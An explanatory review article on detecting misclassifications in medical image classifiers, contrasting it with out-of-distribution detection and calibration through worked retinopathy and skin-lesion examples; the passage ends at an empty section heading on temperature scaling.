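# Misclassification detection in medical image classifiers, and how it differs from out-of-distribution detection

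## What does it mean to flag a classifier's mistakes?

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most are neural networks trained on thousands of images labelled by doctors. Even the best get some images wrong. Misclassification detection tries to identify these errors before anyone knows the true diagnosis. It gives each prediction a confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. A hospital can then accept the predictions with high scores and pass the rest to a clinician, a step researchers call referral. Some papers instead report an uncertainty score, which is the confidence score with its sign reversed, and some call the whole field failure detection.

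### One photograph, from camera to decision

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is among the leading causes of vision loss worldwide and a frequent test case in this research. A technician photographs the back of the eye, and a grader checks the photograph for small signs such as bleeding and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). One common scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, in which abnormal new vessels have begun to grow. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a neural network on more than 1.6 million such photographs to assign these grades. They repeatedly showed it images of known grade, adjusting its parameters slightly each time so that it assigned more probability to the right grade.

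Suppose a network of this type processes a new photograph. Its final layer produces one raw number, the logit, for each grade. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the five results are positive and add up to one:

p(grade c) = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all five grades

With invented logits, the result might look like this:

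| Grade | Logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Mild | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Moderate | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Severe | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Proliferative | −1.5 | 0.01 |

The predicted class is the grade with the highest probability, here moderate, and its probability, 0.54, is the softmax score. Some systems choose the class by another rule. Krause and colleagues, for instance, checked the proliferative grade first and then moved down the scale, with a threshold at each step, to reach a target sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes that the system catches). In such systems, the softmax score is the probability of the class the system reports.

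Without a safeguard, the classifier reports "moderate". *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes a two-stage safeguard that computes a confidence score for the prediction, then compares the score with a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses g(x) for the confidence score of an image x and τ for the threshold. If g(x) is at least τ, the system releases the prediction. Otherwise it withholds the prediction, and in a hospital the case is referred to a clinician. With the softmax score as g and a threshold of 0.70, the photograph above is referred. If the logit for moderate had been 3.6 instead of 2.6, the score would have been 0.76, and the hospital would have accepted the grade without a clinician checking it.

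Researchers record whether "moderate" was correct with a failure label, which is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 if the two match. If a panel of specialists grades the photograph as mild, the failure label is 1. Developers can compute the label only for test images with a reference diagnosis. In the clinic the label is unknown, so users have to rely on the confidence score instead. The label depends on both the classifier and the image, since a different network might grade the same photograph correctly.

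A useful confidence score ranks wrong predictions below correct ones. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) lists four possible outcomes, taken from an earlier study of skin lesions: correct and certain, correct and uncertain, incorrect and uncertain, and incorrect and certain. A correct but uncertain prediction takes up some of a clinician's time. An incorrect but certain one is a silent failure, because the system accepts it without warning. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) names two defences: building a classifier robust enough to avoid errors, and catching the remaining errors with a confidence score.

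Moving the threshold trades missed errors against unnecessary referrals, but it cannot fix a bad ranking. If a wrong prediction has a confidence score of 0.95 and most correct ones score 0.90, any threshold that catches the wrong one also refers most of the correct ones.

### Why classifiers err on familiar images

Classifiers make errors when conditions change, such as when images come from a new scanner or show a disease that the training images did not include. But Bernhardt and colleagues point out that no model is free of error even on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same population of patients, scanners and classes as the training images, and that these will be the majority of inputs in most deployments.

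Krause and colleagues' network was a good classifier by the standards of 2017, roughly level with individual ophthalmologists, but it still regularly made mistakes on ordinary photographs. They tested it on 1,958 photographs from the same group of screening clinics that had supplied much of its training data. In 257 cases, its grade differed from the one three retina specialists had agreed on. Most of these differences were a single step on the scale, but 56 were two steps or more. In 53 of those 56, the network's grade was too severe, which Krause and colleagues attribute to their decision to set the system for high sensitivity.

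Some of these mistakes come from the image itself. A speck of dust on the lens can look like a microaneurysm, and a microaneurysm can look like a small haemorrhage. When there are no other findings, telling a microaneurysm from a haemorrhage decides whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. The specialists reviewed the cases where most ophthalmologists had departed from the agreed grade, and found that 36% of the errors came from missing microaneurysms, 20% from artefacts and 16% from confusing microaneurysms with haemorrhages. A network works from the same photographs, often reduced in size. An earlier network used images of 299 by 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm could occupy a single pixel or less.

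Rare presentations of a disease are another source of mistakes. A training label such as "disease present" covers many different appearances, and a classifier may do well on the common ones and badly on the others. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. These subsets tended to be uncommon, visually subtle or poorly labelled, or to involve a misleading cue that accompanied the disease. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) discusses the same failures and adds that the records most readily available to developers do not always match the groups on which a system fails.

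A rare presentation is often a case of too little training data. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned epistemic, and more training examples may well reduce it. They distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image and remains however many examples are added. This distinction matters for the design of scores. *CUPID* (2026) adds an estimate of each kind to a single model and tests both estimates on misclassification detection. The aleatoric estimate did best on a set of glaucoma images, and the epistemic estimate did best on a set of skin lesions. The paper concludes that different sources of uncertainty dominate in the two datasets. This is inferred from which score did best, so it is suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that different classifiers' mistakes can have different origins.

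In other cases, the label treated as correct is itself in doubt. Krause and colleagues cite agreement between retinopathy graders of 0.40 to 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In their own study, a majority vote among three retina specialists working independently found 88.1% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. The specialists identified the other 11.9% only after discussing their disagreements. Most medical datasets are labelled without that discussion. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that a majority vote gives an image the same label whether six of ten experts call it positive or all ten do. When they kept the votes as fractions in tests on skin images and chest X-rays, the ranking of models often changed.

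In misclassification detection, every error in the reference label carries over to the failure label. Some predictions are therefore counted as failures when the classifier was right and the experts' majority vote was wrong. When the experts disagree about an image, a low confidence score seems reasonable even if the prediction matches the majority.

### One baseline for two problems

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) is the field's standard starting point, although it contains no medical images. It covers two problems. The first is predicting whether a trained classifier will get a particular test example wrong. The second is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different population than the training images, whether or not the classifier gets it right.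 One of the paper's opening examples is a medical diagnostic model that keeps answering with high confidence when it should flag difficult cases for a human.

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" proposed the softmax score as a baseline for both problems, but warned against interpreting it directly as a probability. A network that classifies handwritten digits gave random noise an average softmax score of 91%. This happens partly because the exponential in the softmax function turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

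The softmax scores were much more reliable for ranking answers than as probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network got about 5% of the test images wrong, and its wrong answers had an average softmax score of 80%. Yet a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. This percentage is called the error AUROC, and random scores would give 50%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error rate was about 21% and the error AUROC was 87%. Softmax scores also separated CIFAR-10 images from unrelated photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 95%.

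The two problems had already begun to diverge in that paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel built an extra module that learned to tell clean inputs from artificially distorted ones. It clearly outperformed the softmax score, but they tested it only on OOD detection. In one of their speech experiments, the distortions hardly affected the classifier's error rate, which was 29.69% on the normal test recordings and 30.43% on the distorted ones, yet the module still recognised the distorted recordings very well. Detecting such a change may be useful to an engineer, but it does little to identify the roughly 30% of recordings that the classifier gets wrong with or without the distortion.

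In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues counted four research fields that claimed to guard against a classifier's errors: misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification, which lets a classifier abstain, and predictive uncertainty quantification, which tries to attach meaningful confidence values to predictions. Each field had its own metrics and baselines, so methods from different fields were seldom compared in the same test. Research on uncertainty often mixed the ranking of predictions with calibration. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so 80% of the predictions given 80% confidence should be right.

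Medical imaging studies are also inconsistent about what they measure. Kurz and colleagues reviewed 22 studies published between 2016 and 2021 and found that some measured accuracy after discarding uncertain cases, some measured calibration and others measured OOD detection. Two of the studies, one on breast cancer and one on COVID-19, had the same lead author but used metrics that made their results impossible to compare. In the same year as the review, Bernhardt and colleagues complained that very little work on confidence scores had examined how well the scores detect ordinary, in-distribution mistakes.

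### With a reader, and without one

How much a silent failure matters depends on who else looks at the image. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI in its procedure codes, sorts software by its role in care, using definitions revised in May 2026. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves the interpretation and the report to a physician. Augmentative software goes further, producing output such as a risk score or a classification, but draws no independent conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data with no physician involved at the time.

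With the first two kinds, a physician has a chance to notice an error, but may miss it. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis in which incorrect predictions misled human readers, including experts. A confidence score might help in these cases too, by flagging the predictions that readers should doubt.

Autonomous retinal screening removes that reader. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device of its type, for use in primary care. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, if the photographs are of sufficient quality, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends rescreening in 12 months. The quality check guards against unusable photographs but doesn't test whether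 the result is right. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes, 198 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The system detected 87.2% of these cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without more than mild disease.

Those are respectable figures, and many of the patients might otherwise have had no screening at all. But while patients with a false positive are referred to a specialist, who can correct the error, those with a false negative, about one in eight of the people with the disease, are sent home for a year. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) notes that taking the clinician out of the loop also deprives the system of continual feedback on its answers.

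*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) repeats the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the vendor of another autonomous system, report three validation studies of that system in over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Other developers still rely on specialists for some cases. Xi (2026), in *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection*, summarises a study of a model that reads three-dimensional retinal scans for swelling at the centre of the retina. In a real-world screening programme, the model flagged uncertain cases for specialist review, and its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were all above 90%.

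## Why is detecting mistakes a different problem from detecting unfamiliar images?

Imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into moles, melanomas and basal cell carcinomas, the commonest skin cancer. Its developers trained it on photographs from one hospital's camera. A new photograph may or may not resemble those images, and the classifier's answer may be right or wrong, so there are four combinations:

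| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | An ordinary mole from the usual camera, which the classifier calls a mole | An early melanoma from the usual camera, which looks much like a mole and which the classifier calls a mole |
| **Unfamiliar image** | An ordinary mole photographed with a phone, which the classifier calls a mole | A Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare cancer that is not among the three classes, which the classifier calls a basal cell carcinoma |

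Misclassification detection is meant to refer both cases in the right-hand column, while OOD detection is meant to flag both cases in the bottom row. These goals agree on the mole from the usual camera and the Merkel cell carcinoma, but conflict on the early melanoma and the phone photograph.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier's model scope as the set of inputs it gets right. This set overlaps with the training distribution but doesn't match it, so a hospital that relied on an OOD detector to catch mistakes could needlessly refer an unfamiliar phone photograph that the classifier got right. It could also accept a familiar-looking early melanoma that the classifier got wrong, which is far more dangerous. Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection was always a stand-in for error detection, based on the belief that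 a network is reliable on inputs that resemble its training data.

### Two labels for one photograph

Jaeger and colleagues define the failure label as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so it depends on the image, its true class and the classifier's parameters. OOD researchers instead use an outlier label, which is 1 for an image from outside the training distribution and 0 otherwise, and which does not depend on the parameters. If the developers retrain the skin classifier and it then recognises the early melanoma, the failure label for that photograph changes from 1 to 0, but the outlier label stays at 0.

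Both fields compute AUROC with the same formula but different labels, so an AUROC of 95% can mean that a score separates either right answers from wrong ones or familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

The outlier label is also harder to define. The Merkel cell carcinoma is clearly an outlier, because the classifier has no class for it. Researchers call this a new-class shift. The phone photograph is an example of covariate shift, in which images look different but the existing labels still apply, and here someone has to decide how different is different enough. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by brightening photographs from CIFAR-10:

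| Brightness factor | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

At a factor of 2, the photographs look unusual but the classifier still gets four out of five right, so it isn't obvious whether a detector should reject them. One research group tried to settle such questions by asking two people to label outliers and keeping only the images on which both agreed. Guérin and colleagues object that images that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a network. They also consider calling a whole set of images OOD once accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That definition is unambiguous and might help a hospital notice that performance has dropped over several months, but the hospital couldn't use it to decide which photograph to refer.

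The failure label inherits errors in the reference diagnosis, but at least nobody has to decide what counts as familiar.

The choice of label affects which scores look good. Jaeger and colleagues point out that on a standard OOD benchmark, a score does better if it accepts familiar images, whether or not the classifier gets them right. A score that gave the early melanoma low confidence would do worse, even though this is what the hospital wants. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested a range of OOD methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers with four sets of outliers. Every method was much better at telling outliers from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones. Existing OOD scores evidently give many ordinary mistakes low confidence, which the benchmark counts as false alarms.

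### What the best possible score would measure

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compare the two problems by working out the ideal score for each, assuming all the true probabilities are known. No real system has these probabilities, but the ideal scores show what a practical score should estimate.

Write p\*(y|x) for the true probability that an image like x belongs to class y. If 45 of every 100 lesions that look exactly like x are melanomas, p\*(melanoma|x) is 0.45. The classifier's answer for x is ŷ. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss at x is simply the probability that the answer is wrong:

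T\*(x) = 1 − p\*(ŷ|x)

This is the conditional risk, T\*(x). Suppose a hospital wants to accept a fixed share of cases with as few errors as possible. The best rule, which Paplhám and colleagues credit to Chow (1970), is to accept x when T\*(x) is at most some threshold τ. If a rule accepts a lesion with a 30% risk of error and refers one with a 10% risk, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors without changing the number of referrals. The hospital can keep making such swaps until every accepted case has a lower risk than every referred one, which is Chow's rule.

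For OOD detection, let p_id(x) be the density of images like x in the training population and p_ood(x) their density in the other population. The best rule flags x when

p_ood(x) / p_id(x) > τ

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). Flagging a certain kind of image catches outliers in proportion to p_ood and raises false alarms in proportion to p_id. Flagging the images with the highest p_ood/p_id therefore catches the most outliers per false alarm, and no other score catches more outliers than this ratio at the same false-alarm rate.

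The density ratio does not include the classifier's answer, its loss or the true class probabilities. Two photographs from the usual camera might both have a density a hundred times higher in the training population than outside it, yet the classifier could have a 1% risk of error on one, a textbook mole, and a 45% risk on the other, a different lesion. Because their density ratios are identical, even a perfect OOD score would be the same for both. Retraining the classifier would change the risks but not the ratios.

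*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reaches much the same conclusion. Its ideal rule for catching mistakes rejects images whose most probable class has a low probability, which is Chow's rule for a classifier that always picks the most probable class. Such images lie between two classes, where there may be plenty of training images, so an OOD method that estimates density won't necessarily reject them. The paper found that OOD methods often made right and wrong answers harder to separate. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies that support this view. On medical images, Bernhardt and colleagues found that better OOD detection did not reliably come with better detection of mistakes.

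### Ignorance is only part of the risk

A possible reply is that a score should measure what the model has not learned, since this would cover both strange images and the familiar ones it handles badly. This is epistemic uncertainty, and Paplhám and colleagues show why it is insufficient for catching mistakes. They split the conditional risk into two parts:

T\*(x) = A\*(x) + E\*(x)

A\*(x) is the aleatoric part, the risk that would remain even for the best possible classifier. E\*(x) is the epistemic part, also called the regret, which is the extra risk that comes from this classifier's shortcomings. With a loss of 1 for each error, A\*(x) is one minus the probability of the most likely class. Here are three invented lesions, all of which the classifier calls moles:

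| Lesion | True probability of mole | True probability of melanoma | A\* | E\* | T\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mole | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous lesion | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Melanoma with a rare appearance | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A perfect epistemic score flags the rare melanoma, because a better classifier would have handled it better. But it gives the ambiguous lesion the same score as the textbook mole, because "mole" is the best available answer for both. If the hospital accepts that answer for lesions like the ambiguous one, the hospital will be wrong 45% of the time.

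Paplhám and colleagues prove a more general theorem. Suppose a hospital sets one limit on the average risk among accepted cases and another on the average regret, and wants to accept as many cases as possible within both. Under mild technical conditions, the best rule accepts x when

(1 − λ) A\*(x) + λ E\*(x) ≤ τ

for some λ between ½ and 1. When λ is ½, the two parts have equal weight and the rule is the same as Chow's, so minimising errors requires both kinds of uncertainty. When λ is 1, the aleatoric part disappears and the rule controls regret alone. An epistemic score is therefore ideal for finding cases that a better model would get right. The cases that are most likely to be wrong are a different set.

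How much this matters in practice depends on the images. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and used the spread of votes to estimate p\*. One was CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty votes for each of 10,000 photographs. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores reduced risk and again by how well they reduced regret. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96, because risk and regret put the photographs in nearly the same order. The ranking by regret correlated only weakly with the ranking by OOD detection, at 0.18 for outliers similar to the training images and 0.04 for very different ones.

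Risk and regret differed more clearly where more of the risk came from ambiguity. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation between the risk and regret rankings fell to 0.25 when the networks had trained on the full spread of votes. On QualityMRI, a set of MRI scans, regret made up only 5% of the risk under the same kind of training, compared with 48% when each scan had a single label. One would expect this pattern to matter in medicine, where experts often disagree. However, the regret rankings on QualityMRI were not stable between training runs, so these scans can't be used to tell whether the choice of score makes a difference.

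### A perfect outlier detector on 10,000 images

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a classifier on 10,000 images. The classifier gets 200 of them wrong because they belong to classes that were not in its training data. The other 9,800 are familiar, but it still gets 10% of them, or 980, wrong. An OOD detector could miss all 980 of these errors, even if it flagged every unfamiliar image.

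| | Images | Wrong answers | Wrong answers caught by a perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Familiar images | 9,800 | 980 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,180 | 200 (17%) |

The detector flags every out-of-distribution (OOD) image and no others, for an OOD AUROC of 100%, but it misses 980 of the classifier's 1,180 mistakes. The error rate among accepted cases falls only from 11.8% to 10%.

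The result depends on how common unseen classes are. If they make up a share u of the images and the classifier gets a share e of the familiar ones wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches this fraction of all mistakes:

u / (u + (1 − u) e)

If the error rate on familiar images, e, is 10%, unseen classes would have to make up about 9% of all images for the detector to catch half the mistakes. The detector catches a larger share of the mistakes when the classifier is better. If e were 2%, the same 200 outliers would be just over half of all mistakes.

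Covariate shift adds needless referrals. Suppose 1,000 of the familiar images came from a new scanner instead, and the classifier got 850 of them right. A perfect OOD detector would now flag 1,200 images, including those 850, and would still miss the 880 mistakes on the remaining familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues did a similar test with real images. They combined three standard collections of small photographs with 27 sets of outliers, which included new classes, image distortions and images that an attacker had subtly altered. For two types of network, they calculated how well a perfect OOD detector would detect errors. They also compared six practical methods. They concluded that excellent OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking methods by OOD performance does not show which is best at catching errors. None of their images were medical, but the argument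 does not depend on the type of image.

### Why classifiers are poor judges of what is unfamiliar

Most OOD methods take a score from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores measure whether an image has unusual features, or whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, but not whether the image comes from a different population.

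To test feature-based scores, they trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They used the Mahalanobis score, which is based on an image's features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. It measures how far these lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for how widely the training features spread in each direction. A large distance marks the image as unfamiliar. The dogs' features largely overlapped with those of cats, and the score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Likewise, the imaginary skin classifier could learn its classes without learning what distinguishes Merkel cell carcinoma from them.

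A better distance measure would not fully solve this. Li, Lu and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and used their features to train a simple classifier to tell familiar images from outliers. The classifier had labels for both groups, which real OOD detectors never have, but it still could not separate them completely when the outliers resembled the familiar classes. Its AUROC stayed below 95% even with features from the largest network, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, and no method that relies on those features could be expected to do better.

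Uncertainty scores such as the softmax score failed to separate familiar images from outliers for two reasons. First, some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably be unsure about them even though they are familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores separated these photographs from outliers, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Second, some outliers received confident answers. Across 14 networks, uncertainty thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average.

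Low confidence on a familiar image is a failure in out-of-distribution detection, but it can be appropriate in misclassification detection. If a familiar photograph shows two objects and the classifier must name one, or if a skin lesion is ambiguous, the answer may well count as wrong, so confidence should be low. A confident answer about an unseen class is a failure in both tasks, because the answer is always wrong and the system accepts it.

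Li, Lu and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies, including the use of epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as a model receives more training data. With unlimited data it would vanish, even though images from other populations would still exist. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a model that tracked its epistemic uncertainty got worse at OOD detection as the training set grew.

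Modelling the familiar images directly has a different drawback, which is that it also flags familiar images that are rare. Suppose each image is a single number, with familiar images following a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers following one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar images gives −3 and 3 the same low density, so it flags both. But the density ratio p_ood/p_id is about 55 at 3 and about 0.0003 at −3, so an image at −3 is almost certainly familiar. Ranking images by this ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the perfect model of familiar images. Computing the ratio requires some knowledge of what the outliers look like, which hospitals seldom have.

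Developers can also train the network to be unsure about sample outliers. In one test by Li, Lu and colleagues, this improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. They suggest that for images from another hospital, a classifier that keeps working may be better than one that only reports a difference. In the example at the start of this section, that means accepting the correctly classified phone photograph.

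### Separate tests or a single one?

There is nevertheless a good case for treating the two problems together. A classifier can only assign classes it was trained on, so it misclassifies every image from an unseen class, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) note in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. A detector meant to catch all mistakes has to catch these too, and a test that uses only familiar images doesn't measure whether it does.

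Basic probability shows how the two ideal scores fit together. Let w(x) be the probability that an image like x comes from an unseen class, which rises with the density ratio. The total probability of a mistake is then

w(x) + (1 − w(x)) T\*(x)

The value is high for an image that is almost certainly from an unseen class, regardless of its T\*, and close to T\* for an image that is almost certainly familiar. A perfect detector of all mistakes therefore needs both T\* and the probability that the image is from an unseen class. An OOD score estimates only that probability.

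Galil and colleagues also found some evidence that the two abilities are correlated. They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on unseen classes, mostly with the softmax score. Classifiers that were more accurate, or better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones on familiar images, tended to be better at detecting unseen classes. But this correlation is across different classifiers. A stronger network may well improve both abilities, while changing the scoring method on the same network helps one and harms the other. Even strong classifiers failed on hard cases. All 525 labelled more than half the photographs of viceroy butterflies, an unseen class, as monarchs, a familiar class that looks almost identical.

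Two papers from 2022 appear to disagree about how to evaluate methods for detecting a classifier's errors. Jaeger and colleagues called for a single evaluation protocol for all such methods, covering ordinary images, covariate shifts and new classes. Bernhardt and colleagues called the detection of ordinary mistakes an "orthogonal, complementary" task to out-of-distribution detection and wanted researchers to evaluate it separately.

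The two demands are compatible. Both papers object when researchers say they want to catch errors but then test whether a score can spot outliers, and both want scores judged against the failure label. The unified protocol also reports results on ordinary test images separately from results under each kind of shift, so a study that follows it provides the separate figure that Bernhardt and colleagues ask for.

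Jaeger and colleagues make an exception that brings the positions closer. When they score a method on new classes, they remove the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, because those mistakes would obscure how well the method handles the new classes. In the 10,000-image example, this removes 980 images and leaves 8,820 familiar ones with right answers and 200 unfamiliar ones with wrong answers. The failure label and the outlier label then match for every remaining image, so OOD detection is a special case of the unified protocol in which the classifier makes no mistakes on familiar images.

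Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to test detection methods on familiar images. Bernhardt and colleagues expect most images in most deployments to be familiar, and study only those. Jaeger and colleagues consider this test incomplete because a method may do well on it and still fail when the images change. In their tests, none of the specialised methods beat the softmax score across the full range of conditions.

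Some methods alter the classifier to produce a confidence score, and the papers also differ on how to account for this. Bernhardt and colleagues keep the classifier the same wherever they can and measure only how well each score ranks the classifier's answers. Jaeger and colleagues want one figure that also reflects accuracy, because a method could otherwise get a better ranking result by making the classifier worse and adding easily detected mistakes. The narrower measure seems more informative for a researcher comparing scores on one classifier, but a hospital choosing between complete systems also needs to know how many mistakes each system makes.

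The newest proposal, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), accepts an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their own thresholds. Its motivating example compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with ordinary training and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made the network better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but its confidence scores became worse at identifying mistakes on familiar images, so separate tests gave no overall winner. When Li, Sha and colleagues pooled familiar images and outliers and counted every accepted outlier as an error, the network with ordinary training performed better.

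They report that two scores make a more reliable system than one, although their main measure partly guarantees this. The measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test set, and either threshold can be set so low that its score has no effect, so two scores cannot do worse than either one alone. A hospital has to choose its thresholds in advance, so it has no such guarantee.

A pooled result also depends on how many images from unseen classes the testers include. If these images make up half the test set, a system that is good at spotting them will score well even if it misses most mistakes on familiar images. The ranking of systems could reverse in a clinic where only 2% of images come from unseen classes. Reporting results separately for familiar and unseen classes avoids this problem, because each hospital can weight them by the mix of patients it expects.

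## Why can a well-calibrated classifier still fail to flag its mistakes?

Good calibration, like good OOD detection, does not ensure that a classifier can flag its mistakes. A classifier is well calibrated when the values of its confidence scores match its accuracy. Referring low-scoring cases to catch mistakes depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can be good at either calibration or misclassification detection and bad at the other.

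The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |B| is the number in bin B, acc(B) is the share of those that are right, and conf(B) is their average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, where 0 is perfect. The formula uses only each bin's averages, so the ECE doesn't depend on which predictions within a bin are wrong.

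### Same ranking, different calibration

Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary classifiers that give the same answer as each other on every image. Each image has a value x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the shared answer is right with probability x. Model 1's confidence is x. Model 2's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1x, so it is always at least 90% confident, although half its answers are wrong.

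In a simulation of 10,000 predictions, Model 1 had an ECE of 0.02, which would be zero without sampling noise. Model 2 had an ECE of 0.45, the difference between its average confidence of 0.95 and its accuracy of 0.50. Both models had an error AUROC of 0.82, because confidence increases with x in both.

The exact error AUROC is easy to derive. Among right answers, x has density 2x. Among wrong ones it has density 2(1 − x), so the probability that a random wrong answer has a value below x is 2x − x². The probability that a random right answer outranks a random wrong one is therefore

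∫ 2x (2x − x²) dx from 0 to 1 = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Model 1's confidence is the true probability that each answer is right, so no score computed from the images could rank the answers better. Its error AUROC is still below 1, because some answers with a 90% chance of being right are wrong, and some with a 10% chance are right. An error AUROC of 0.83 alone therefore doesn't show whether a score is mediocre or as good as possible on ambiguous images.

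### Calibrated, but no help in finding mistakes

A classifier that is right on 90% of images and gives every answer a confidence of 90% has an ECE of zero. But its error AUROC is only 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. A hospital could accept all the answers or refer all the cases, but it couldn't use the score to decide which cases to refer.

Suppose half of these images are clear, with a 1% risk of error, and half are difficult, with a 19% risk. The average risk is 10%, so the constant score is still calibrated, but it ignores the difference between the groups. A score that only separated the two groups would have an error AUROC of 0.75. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* uses the term grouping loss for the information lost when images with the same confidence have different true probabilities of being correct, and ECE does not measure it.

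Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give an example in which the worse-calibrated model is better at separating its correct predictions from its mistakes. Model A is 95% accurate and always 95% confident, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for correct and wrong predictions. Model B is 40% accurate, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its expected calibration error is 0.40, but a confidence threshold of 0.5 removes all its mistakes.

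A stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall, would fix much of this problem. Checking the clear and difficult images separately would show that the constant score of 90% is nine points too low for the clear images and nine points too high for the difficult ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) discuss this standard in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and cite a proof by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that achieving strong multicalibration is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's own errors. Sufficiently detailed calibration therefore does bring good error detection, but a low ECE on a whole test set is much weaker evidence of it.

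### Does temperature scaling change the ranking?

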